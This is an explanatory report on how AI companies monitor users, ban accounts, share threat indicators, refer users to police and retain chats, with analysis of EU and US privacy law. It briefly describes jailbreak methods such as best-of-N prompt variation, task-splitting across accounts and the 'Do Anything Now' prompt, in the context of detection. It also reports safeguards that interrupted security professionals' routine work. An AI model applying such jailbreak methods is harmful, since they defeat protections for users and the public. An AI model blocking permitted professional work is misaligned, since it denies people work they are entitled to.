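| Automated flag | OpenAI lists its detection tools | Alarm thresholds and error rates on real traffic |
| Summary | Anthropic used summaries to study banned accounts | What part summaries play in the decision to ban |
| Human review | OpenAI's staff judge flags in context | How many flags they dismiss |
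| Ban | OpenAI also bans the person's other accounts | How much evidence it needs to link two accounts |
| Appeal | Both companies review appeals | Why reversed bans were wrong |
| Sharing | Both pass indicators to other companies | Whether corrections reach everyone who received a claim |
| Publication | Both publish selected cases | How many similar cases they leave out |

Someone who wants to appeal against a Claude ban has to log in with the banned account and fill in a form. Members of an organisation can also request a review if Anthropic has put the whole organisation on hold for unusual activity. A person can lose access this way because of something a colleague did.

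### Why reversed bans don't reveal the error rate

Anthropic publishes totals for bans, appeals and reversals. The appeal figures for late 2025 in the table below come from No AI Lockout, a campaign that reproduces Anthropic's data. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
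| Bans reversed | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Reversals per 100 appeals | 3.3 | 10.6 |

Bans rose almost eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. These totals don't show whether Anthropic banned more people by mistake, or whether its reviewers became better at spotting mistakes or more willing to give second chances.

Nor do they reveal what share of the bans were wrong. If reviewers never reverse a correct ban, then

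reversals = bans × share that are wrong × share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed

Anthropic publishes only the first two quantities. It reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, 0.4% of bans were wrong. If only one in ten wrongly banned users appealed and half of those won, 840,000 bans were wrong, or 7.4%.

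Even 0.4% isn't a safe minimum, because reviewers may restore accounts that did break the rules. For example, an owner might get an account back after a thief used it for fraud. The platform would have correctly detected fraud on the account, even though the owner hadn't committed it.

The number of bans is also a poor guide to the number of people banned. Many banned accounts may belong to proxy services that resell access to Claude, and most of those bans may go unappealed. If 10 million of the banned accounts belonged to such services, and all the reversals were among the other 1.4 million, then 3% of bans on ordinary users would have been reversed. Anthropic also bans people for opening accounts in unsupported countries, which involves no judgement that they are dangerous.

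A company could measure its errors better by having independent reviewers examine a random sample of banned accounts without knowing why it had banned them. If they found 50 mistakes among 1,000 bans, the true error rate would probably be between 4% and 6.5%. The company would need separate samples for different kinds of ban, since it may be very accurate about stolen credit cards and much less accurate about hacking.

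Comparisons between companies are no more reliable. The European Commission reports that online platforms in the EU reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally. That is about three times Anthropic's share, but the platforms' decisions include removals of individual posts, and the mix of people who appealed may differ.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives no worldwide total of bans or appeals. Its separate EU tables count warnings as suspensions, according to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, so the suspension figures include people who received only a warning and are not a count of closed accounts.

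Outside review would help, but reviewers need the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and online platforms, reports that in the "vast majority" of disputes over suspended accounts, the platforms could not or would not supply the content needed to check their decisions (*Transparency Report May 2026*, 2026).

### What companies send one another

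A banned user can move to another company's model, so companies have good reason to warn one another. They mostly share indicators (specific traces such as a web domain, an email address or a file's digital fingerprint) and descriptions of attackers' tactics, such as splitting a forbidden task across several accounts.

A jailbreak prompt can also serve as an indicator. But strangers copy the same text, so a company that receives one should use it to improve its filters, not to link the senders to each other.

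In *A SoK for SoCs*, Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) surveyed 18 people at five organisations who regularly prepare threat intelligence for others, largely by hand. Seventeen said it was hard to avoid exposing sensitive information, and 13 had trouble separating malicious indicators from harmless activity. Mislabelling harmless activity as malicious can lead every recipient to block an innocent person's address or website.

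The researchers also tested whether Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 could do the work, using evidence from 49 malware samples and re-enactments of five real attack campaigns. All three models found only a fraction of the indicators and had trouble supporting every claim with evidence. When the instructions put privacy first, the models removed nearly all the identifying details the researchers had planted, but they didn't judge which details recipients needed.

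The models did better at converting an analyst's findings into STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a common format for exchanging threat intelligence. In a STIX file, one object might describe a network address, another a hacking group, and a third the claimed relationship between them. The models' files preserved the analyst's findings, so any errors in those findings would carry over into the files.

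STIX has an optional confidence field that runs from 0 to 100. Using it can blur the distinction between confidence and likelihood that US intelligence agencies try to preserve. The standard's conversion tables assign 85 to both "high confidence" and "very likely", and 15 to both "low confidence" and "very unlikely". But an analyst who has low confidence in a claim because there is little evidence may have no reason to think it is false.

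Senders often add a marking from the Traffic Light Protocol, which controls how far a recipient may pass the information on:

| Marking | Who may receive it |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individual recipients |
| AMBER+STRICT | Others in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| AMBER | Also the organisation's clients who need it |
| GREEN | The wider security community, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

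The markings do not indicate accuracy. A guess marked RED may reach few people, but they cannot tell from the marking that it is a guess.

AI companies have also agreed to share information with each other. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, agreed to exchange information about threats, weaknesses in their models and worrying capabilities. Companies also work together directly. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had acted against five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and OpenAI closed the groups' accounts.

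A company can also help defenders by sharing the patterns it has found, without passing on anything about individual users. Anthropic contributed some results from its 832 banned accounts to Verizon's annual report on data breaches, and it is discussing possible additions to the ATT&CK catalogue of attack methods with MITRE.

Governments get information about particular users by requesting it or because a company volunteers it. OpenAI (2026) says it answers government requests only if they follow valid legal process or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. It received 794 requests in the first half of 2026, up from 309 in the previous six months. It disclosed data in response to 209 of the earlier 309, including one of the ten emergency requests.

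Reports of child sexual abuse material go through the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for them. OpenAI sent it 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic sent 15,079. About 84% of Anthropic's reports came from matches with known files. A match is strong evidence of what someone uploaded and doesn't require the company to guess what the person intends to do.

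### How a guess turns into a fact

A tentative judgement can lose its caveats even if everyone who handles it is honest. In this invented example, a label passes between two companies:

1. An analyst at company A notices that a new account used the same jailbreak prompt and the same VPN as a known fraud group. The analyst estimates a 30% chance that the group runs the account and notes that both could have copied the prompt from a forum.

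2. A summary for managers calls the account "linked to" the group.

3. Company A sends company B a file with the account's email address and the group's name. The confidence field is blank.

4. Company B adds the address to a blocklist that has no space for doubts, and bans a user who registered with it.

5. Company B reports the ban to company A, where the analyst takes it as confirmation.

The analyst began with odds of 3 to 7, a probability of 30%. Company B would have banned the user whether or not the label was right, so the ban has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 30%. If the analyst instead treats the ban as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, the odds become 30 to 7 and the probability rises to 81%. A third company that hears from both may believe that two investigations agree.

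STIX can help prevent this. Every object has an identifier and can name its creator, so company A could recognise its own claim when it came back. A sender can also revoke an object, but this works only if recipients check for changes and undo any actions they based on the object. Company B may have copied the address into a system that doesn't record where it came from.

### When companies alert the police

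OpenAI formerly described its test for contacting the police as an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* said the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. A case in Canada led to intense criticism of how OpenAI applied its test.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Human reviewers examined the account, and OpenAI banned it but did not alert the police. On February 10, 2026, the account's owner killed eight people, six of them children, and then died by suicide.

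O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, saying the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" when it banned the account. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the shooter had opened a second account, which its system for detecting banned users had missed. The ban therefore closed one account that OpenAI could monitor but did not stop the shooter from using ChatGPT.

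Others dispute that the decision was so clear. Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, says in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police. In a lawsuit filed in California in September, British Columbia alleges that the review team recommended a referral and the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has yet tested that allegation.

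OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to Tumbler Ridge for not alerting the police. On December 3 a US judge ordered the company to release the chat logs, except for parts about weapons and explosives, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Four days later OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn the police. It said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) relays the details from TechCrunch). Those refusals support OpenAI's claim that the model resisted, but they also gave the company many chances to notice a persistent user.

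The logs should help outsiders assess the decision, but reading them after the attack will make the danger look more obvious than it was. To assess the decision fairly, outsiders would also need to know how many other accounts looked equally alarming in June 2025 and what their owners did next. A referral would have been an easy choice if there were only five such accounts, but with 5,000, the police would have had to find one future killer among thousands of other people.

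OpenAI had begun to loosen its referral criteria before the letter. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time for the company to refer an account. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the Tumbler Ridge account under the new rules. Staff have continued to disagree about other cases, and AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) describes employees raising alarms about violent plans that the company had not reported.

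OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 and said they were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no earlier figure and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including those numbers.

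One of OpenAI's referrals concerned a 25-year-old man in Florida who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. The company alerted the FBI, and local police found that she had saved many harassing and threatening messages from him. He pleaded guilty to three felony charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). He had also told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none (박, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, 2026). The messages she had saved made the case much stronger than the chats alone, though nobody can know whether he would have killed her.

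A case in Brazil is harder to judge. Police arrested a farmer, accusing him of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in detention and was then released with an electronic tag. Rijo reports that the farmer's lawyer denies his client's guilt and argues that OpenAI supplied only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

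The Florida file also lacked the chatbot's replies. Without them, an officer can't easily tell whether "I'd wait for him outside" is a threat, an answer to a question about a novel, or a line from a game that the chatbot had started. Someone testing a jailbreak may also write violent scenes only to see whether the model continues them, which is hard to recognize from the prompts alone.

Less is public about how Anthropic decides whether to report users to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) discusses two such reports within six weeks and says that the company had published no threshold for either. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) found at least nine reports that year about threats to the company's staff and offices. Five concerned threats made in conversations with Claude, and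 Anthropic gave the police identifying information about those users, even when its security staff doubted that the threats were credible.

Anthropic was the target of the threat, which gave it a reason to be more cautious than it might be for a stranger, though it could argue that the police are better placed to judge a threat. If it reports the threat without mentioning its staff's doubts, officers may assume that a company with access to the whole conversation considered the danger real. Knowing about those doubts would let officers respond with a phone call or a visit.

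A looser referral rule would miss fewer warnings but produce more wrongful reports, so the choice depends on the size of each change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict rule produces 100 referrals in three months and catches eight people who would have attacked someone. A looser rule produces 2,000 referrals and catches 16 such people. That is about 240 more referrals for each additional person caught.

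That might be worthwhile if most referrals led to a short conversation with a trained officer, but it would be much harder to justify if they led to armed raids or weeks in detention. OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. People who fear a police visit might also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, and then it could no longer urge them to get help.

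A platform can reduce both harms by giving the police the model's replies as well as the user's messages, along with its own doubts and any evidence that someone else may have used the account. After an urgent call, it can send these details as soon as they are ready. It should also ask the police what happened, because without knowing the outcomes it can't tell whether its threshold is too high or too low.

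### A record that keeps its doubts

A good record makes it hard for later readers to confuse what the analyst saw with what the analyst concluded. In a hypothetical case, a user asks for code that copies saved passwords from web browsers. The user applies a jailbreak template from a public website and connects through a VPN address that a fraud group called Heron has also used. The user writes in Russian and says the work is for a client.

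The table compares a careful record of the case with one that overclaims:

| Field | Careful record | Overclaiming record |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 22 requests for password-copying code, November 3–5, 2026; 19 refused, 3 partly answered. Public jailbreak template. Prompts in Russian. One VPN address in common with Heron. User mentioned a client. | A Russian hacker used an advanced jailbreak to build malware. |
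| Inference | A: The user wanted working code (very likely). B: The user meant to steal passwords (roughly even chance). C: The user works with Heron (unlikely). | The user is a member of Heron. |
| Confidence | A: high, because the requests are explicit. B: low, because nobody has checked the claim about a client. C: low, because many people share VPN addresses. | High |
| Alternative explanations | An authorised security test, a student's experiment, another customer of the same VPN, or someone else using the account. | None |
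| Permitted use | Refuse similar requests and ask for proof of the client's permission. Share the template and the method, but not the user's details or the link to Heron. | Ban the user and send their details to other companies and the police. |
| Expiry date | C: December 5, 2026. A and B: May 5, 2027. Renew only with new evidence. | None |

The overclaiming record presents a language as a nationality, a public template as a sign of skill, a shared address as gang membership, and the three partial answers as finished malware. A reader can't detect these overclaims from the record because its observation field contains only conclusions.

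The three inferences need separate estimates because they rest on different evidence. If the record had a single confidence level, readers could easily mistake the high confidence in A for confidence in C. The link to Heron also expires first, since thousands of people may use the same VPN address within a month.

Suppose the user appeals and sends a contract in which a company hires them to test its security. The reviewer confirms the contract with the company and lowers the probability of B, but leaves the record of the 22 requests unchanged. If the platform had used the overclaiming record, the contract would not obviously contradict anything in it, because a member of Heron could also have an honest job. The platform would also have to find every company and police force that had received the user's details and ask them to correct their records.

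## Privacy and legal limits on profiling users

The user in that example could get the record changed because a ban had alerted them to it. Many people never learn what a platform has inferred about them, and the law gives them less control over those inferences than over the facts they typed in.

### Harm from right guesses and wrong ones

A wrong inference can lead to a ban or a police visit, but a correct one can also do harm by exposing something the person had chosen to keep private. If a platform infers from months of chats that a user is gay, and a government that punishes homosexuality obtains the file, the correct inference puts the user in danger. Wachter and Mittelstadt (2018), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, warn that Facebook may be able to infer sexual orientation, political opinions and imminent suicide attempts.

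Some inferences are predictions, such as "this user will probably commit fraud," which nobody can disprove with a document as they could a wrong date of birth. Wachter and Mittelstadt want companies to justify high-risk inferences in advance. A company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why it needs the inference, and whether its method is statistically reliable. The person could then challenge the inference. AI platforms would have trouble demonstrating reliability, because they publish no error rates for their threat labels.

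Removing names from a text does little to prevent inferences about its writer. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice what their writing reveals. PII stands for personally identifiable information, such as names and phone numbers. The study showed 240 US adults short invented comments, each of which allowed a language model to infer one of eight traits. Participants recognised the trait 48% of the time, against the 40% expected from random answers. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%).

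The participants then tried to rewrite the comments so that a model could no longer infer the trait, and 28% of their rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. Rescriber, a tool that finds and replaces personal information, succeeded 24% of the time with placeholders and 12% with more general words, and it found nothing to replace in about a fifth of the comments. Rescriber did poorly because it was not designed to stop inference. One comment mentioned driving people around, and the model inferred that the writer was a taxi driver. A participant changed driving people around to giving people rides, which left the clue in place.

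These were single comments by fictional people, and the participants knew which trait to hide. A long chat history contains many more clues. In the study of donated ChatGPT histories, a model could still guess most people's countries after the researchers removed messages that stated other personal traits.

### What EU law covers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed personal data in the European Union since 2018, including data held by foreign companies that offer services to people there. Scholars disagree about how far it covers a company's own conclusions about a person. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held that the facts in an immigration file were personal data but the legal analysis was not. In 2017 it held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were personal data. An analyst's note that a user probably belongs to a fraud group seems closer to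 the examiner's comments, because it assesses a particular person. If the note is personal data, the user could ask for a copy, but the right to correct an opinion is much weaker than the right to correct a fact.

Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability, behaviour or location. A system that scores accounts for likely misuse fits this definition. An analyst who reads one conversation and writes down an opinion probably isn't profiling, though most investigations start with an automated flag.

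It is less clear when a threat label concerns an identifiable person. A label on an account with an email address usually does, but a name for a group of unknown hackers may not. In 2025 the Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal for the company that holds the key without being personal for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify anyone. Hashed email addresses are therefore still personal data for a recipient that can match them to its own customers, which is usually why companies send them. If the recipient can't match them, the sender might argue that they are not personal data for that recipient.

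Profiling is legal under the GDPR if the company has one of the legal bases in Article 6. Platforms would probably rely on legitimate interests, which requires that the processing be necessary and that the user's rights not outweigh the company's interest. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests, so a platform that tracks stolen payment cards has a strong case. It would have a much weaker case for guessing a jailbreaker's gender, because it rarely needs to know.

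Sharing user data with the police is harder to justify. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that a commercial company can't, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in giving information to the police to prevent or prosecute crime. The company can still share the information if a law requires it to, and Article 6 allows processing that protects someone's life. The Digital Services Act requires hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten life or safety, but lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot is a hosting service. A company that voluntarily reports a planned killing to the police therefore has a firmer legal basis in Europe than one that reports a user who seems to be writing malware.

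Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to data about ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation, among other things. A company needs a specific exception, such as explicit consent, to process such data, and a legitimate interest is not enough. Age, gender, nationality and native language are not on the list. The article could easily apply to threat intelligence. "Politically motivated hacker" describes a political opinion, and a system that looks for suicidal thoughts produces health data.

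Lawyers used to argue about whether Article 9 applies if a company isn't trying to learn a sensitive trait. In the Meta case, the court held that it applies whatever the company's aim and whether or not the information is correct, so a wrong guess about someone's religion can also break the rule. How far this ruling extends is unsettled, because almost any long chat history reveals something sensitive. On the broadest reading, a platform could hardly scan European users' chats without their explicit consent or a law that permits it.

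Article 10 of the GDPR restricts data about criminal convictions and offences. A private company may process such data only under the control of an official authority or if a law with suitable safeguards permits it. Most jailbreak attempts are not crimes, so a record of one would usually fall outside the article. Writing that a user "runs a phishing campaign" is an accusation of a crime, but it is disputed whether a company's unproven suspicion counts as data about an offence, and national laws differ. British law, which kept most of the GDPR after Brexit, expressly includes allegations. "Threat actor" is a vaguer term, but using it probably wouldn't exempt a company from the article if the rest of the record describes a crime.

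Article 22 of the GDPR limits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law permits them or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person contest the decision and have a human reconsider it. An automatic ban could qualify, especially if the person loses a paid tool they need for work, but a court might decide that losing a free chatbot account is not significant enough.

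Involving a human doesn't always take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud with little more than symbolic human involvement. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself a decision if lenders relied on it heavily. By the same reasoning, an AI company that shares automated threat labels might be responsible under Article 22 when another company bans people because of them.

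Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has also banned using AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment is based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover AI that helps a human assess someone's involvement in a crime on the basis of objective, verifiable facts directly linked to that crime. The Act's preamble lists nationality and place of residence among the characteristics that cannot be the sole basis for such an assessment.

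A system that rated users as future hackers from their language, country and age would come close to what the Act bans. A label based on what a user asked for is easier to defend. The ban also leaves a large gap because it covers only ratings based "solely" on profiling. A company could add one relevant fact and argue that the ban no longer applies.

People also disagree about whether the article covers private companies. It doesn't mention the police, so it could apply to anyone. But the European Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines say that it covers private companies mainly when they act for law enforcement or have a legal duty to assess the risk of crime. The guidelines exclude a company that profiles customers to protect its own business if any prediction of crime is incidental. A platform that scored users to decide whom to report to the police would have trouble using that exclusion.

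The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, left this ban in place. It postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. Some police profiling tools are high-risk, but a platform's own misuse detection generally isn't, so the delay has little effect on AI companies that profile their users to detect misuse. The Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. One would let a company automate a decision that a contract requires even if a human could have made it, which would make automatic account bans easier to defend.

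### When US companies may give chats to the police

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches, restricts the government, not private companies. An AI company can therefore search its users' chats on its own initiative without violating it. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what some communications companies may disclose. If it applies to chatbots, a company may not give the contents of chats to others unless the user consents or another exception applies.

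The emergency exception in the U.S. Code applies only if the company believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury makes immediate disclosure necessary. A report can therefore be legal even if the company was wrong about the danger. A company that suspects a user of writing malware would usually need a different exception. One covers disclosures that protect the company's own rights or property. Another covers evidence of a crime that the company obtained inadvertently, but a company that scans every chat for signs of crime would struggle to show that it obtained the evidence that way.

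The Act is much less strict about account records than about chats. A company may give records such as a name or email address to anyone except a government. An AI company can therefore identify a suspected attacker to another company more easily than it can share the prompts that raised the suspicion. Without those prompts, it is harder for the second company to check the first one's judgement.

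Governments can also force companies to hand over user data. Under the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, a subpoena is enough for basic details such as a user's name and payment information. For the contents of messages, police generally need a warrant, which requires convincing a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 620 government requests for account information, compared with 146 for content and 28 emergency requests.

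Whether the Act applies to chatbots is uncertain. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that it does, because for more than 20 years courts have treated what people send to websites as electronic communications, even when only a computer receives it. An industry panel reported in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed that many chatbots are probably covered, but warned that a court could disagree because the Act's definitions are outdated.

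The judge who ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, CP24 reported. The ruling concerned which court documents the public could see, and it doesn't settle the question for other courts. If other courts decide that the Act doesn't apply, it would no longer stop AI companies from volunteering chats to the police when there is no emergency. Users would have to rely on company policies and other privacy laws.

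Police might still need a warrant under the Fourth Amendment. The Supreme Court's decision in Chatrie v. United States on June 29, 2026 strengthened that argument. After a 2019 robbery at a Virginia credit union, police used a geofence warrant, which seeks data about every phone near a certain place at a certain time. The court held that people can reasonably expect privacy in their phone's location history even when a company stores it, so obtaining it is a search (Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026)). It left a lower court to decide whether this warrant was reasonable. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that the case involved only a few hours of data, whereas an earlier decision concerned days or months.

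A Best Lawyers article applies the Chatrie decision to chatbots and argues that a prompt reveals more than a web search because people explain their motives and reasoning in it. That is plausible, but Chatrie was about location, and the Supreme Court has not yet extended it to chats. The Perkins Coie panel warned that users might have a weaker claim to privacy if a chatbot passes their data to other companies' tools. More people now use AI agents that do this.

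### Warrants for the person behind a prompt

Police usually know whose chats they want, but in the first known federal warrant to OpenAI, investigators had some prompts and wanted to identify the user who wrote them. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes the case. An undercover Homeland Security Investigations agent had been chatting with the administrator of websites that hosted child sexual abuse material. The administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and answers. The government then asked OpenAI for information about the account behind them, including the user's name, address, payment data and other conversations, and OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet.

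According to Heise's *Precedent*, the prompts were harmless and served only to find the account. Pfefferkorn thinks a false match was very unlikely, because the warrant was for an account that had entered one specific prompt and received two specific, lengthy answers. The FBI has also obtained a suspect's prompts to xAI's chatbot, Grok, but it already knew who that suspect was.

A similar warrant for a jailbreak prompt, sometimes called a reverse prompt warrant, could easily identify the wrong people. Hundreds of WildChat users sent the same "Do Anything Now" prompt, and a warrant for everyone who sent it would expose all of them even if police were looking for only one. Police could reduce the number of matches by also specifying a narrow time period or the chatbot's answer, which varies more than a copied prompt.

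OpenAI's *Law Enforcement Policy* (2025) requires requests to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", which seems to exclude a search for everyone who used a given prompt. But a company can change its policy, and a court can order it to do more. Colorado's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that people have a privacy interest in their search history, and it applied extra scrutiny to a warrant for everyone who had searched for an address. It still allowed prosecutors to use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

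The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants AI companies to store less data and promise to fight bulk requests in court. Google's experience shows why storage matters. Pfefferkorn writes that geofence warrants grew to over a quarter of the US warrants Google received, until the company changed how it stored location data and could no longer answer them.

### How long companies keep chats

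Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six of these models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5.2. The rule took effect on June 9, 2026, and also applies when customers use the models through another company's cloud. It mainly affected businesses with zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic didn't store their chats, because the company already stored consumers' chats.

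Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the company's staff can't read stored chats by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and the system logs each access. Anthropic deletes the chats after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. It can keep flagged chats for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. In 2025, Anthropic's consumer policy also allowed it to keep the safety scores for up to seven years. If that policy still applies, Anthropic could keep a score for five years after deleting the chat needed to check it.

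In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* described an alternative for businesses, a system that stores the chats in a cloud account the customer controls. Anthropic's software scans them for misuse and sends any flags to the customer, whose staff can review them. The company planned to introduce the system in stages from the autumn. Until then, eligible customers can use the Fable models for internal work with zero retention, so the default 30-day retention no longer applies to everyone.

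OpenAI offers zero retention for its most capable models to approved businesses. It has also announced Private Safety Processing, which scans a customer's stored chats and reports only a label for the type of activity. If the label is wrong, OpenAI may not be able to tell, because it won't have the conversation.

### Whether longer retention is worth it

The security argument is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works. If each variation independently had a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 300 would work is about 95%. A filter that deleted each request immediately would check the 300 prompts separately and might not detect that they were part of a single attack.

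Stored chats can also help the victims of stolen accounts, because a company needs a record of an account's normal use to notice a sudden change. They can also help human reviewers protect innocent people, because a reviewer may see from the surrounding conversation that a flagged user is a security researcher. Without that conversation, neither the reviewer nor the user could easily show that the flag was wrong.

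These are good reasons to keep some data, but Anthropic hasn't published evidence that 30 days is the right period. It would need to show how many serious attacks it catches after 7, 30 or 90 days. With a longer period, Anthropic would catch more of the patient attackers, but a thief or a court could also obtain more data.

Reviewers would mostly read the chats of harmless people. In the earlier example of a platform with a million users, the monitor flagged about 54 harmless people for each malicious one. The loss of privacy would also be uneven. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that Fable's safeguards were so broad that they interrupted security professionals' routine work. If the same kind of mistake affects the flags that prevent deletion, Anthropic will keep their chats longer than most people's.

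Businesses objected strongly to Anthropic's data retention requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that storing client data with Anthropic could breach confidentiality duties or privacy rules, and that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its secret questions.

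The alternative designs may not satisfy the critics. DeepLearning.AI points out that software has to read a chat to scan it, wherever the chat is stored, and that neither company had published an independent audit or its exact criteria for unsafe activity. Giving customers control also creates a security problem, because a dishonest customer could ignore flags about its own conduct and Anthropic might find it harder to connect attacks that use several customers' accounts.

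Anthropic worked with more than 100 businesses on its new system, but individual users have had less influence. A hobbyist with a personal account can't store their own logs or appoint the reviewer. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, alleging that people at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). Whatever the court decides, a user who expects no one to read their chats understands a promise of privacy differently from a company that allows several people to read them.

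Courts can also override a company's deletion rules. In the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said customers with zero retention were unaffected because it had never stored their data.

### Studying usage without profiling each user

A company can sometimes study how people misuse its model without knowing who they are. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes Anthropic's system for finding patterns across large numbers of conversations. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details. Software then groups similar summaries, and another model writes a title and description for each group. The system drops groups that contain too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.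 An analyst might learn that many people are asking for help with a certain kind of scam without seeing their names or messages.

The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. That accuracy is enough to show which topics are common, but it can be misleading about rare ones. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 conversations are about stealing passwords and that Clio sorts them all into 20 topics. If it is right 94% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly, it will put 940 of the 1,000 in the password group, along with about 313 conversations about something else, which would make up a quarter of the group.

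Real conversations may also be harder to sort than invented ones, especially jailbreak attempts that disguise their purpose. If a fraudster claims to want help with a novel, a summary could describe the request that way. Clio's privacy check is also a language model. It found almost no private details in the final descriptions, but there is no mathematical guarantee that a description can't be used to identify someone, particularly if the group shares an unusual job or illness.

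Clio helped Anthropic find mistakes in its other safeguards, which had wrongly flagged job seekers uploading their own CVs, programmers asking about security, and players discussing combat in Dungeons & Dragons. A company can correct these errors for everyone without reading any individual user's history.

Clio also found a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation looked like a violation, but the pattern across them did, and Anthropic removed the accounts. To do that, it had to trace the anonymous group back to the people in it. Anthropic lets authorised staff use Clio with weaker privacy protections for safety investigations, so the company can use the same system to avoid profiling users or to decide which ones to profile.
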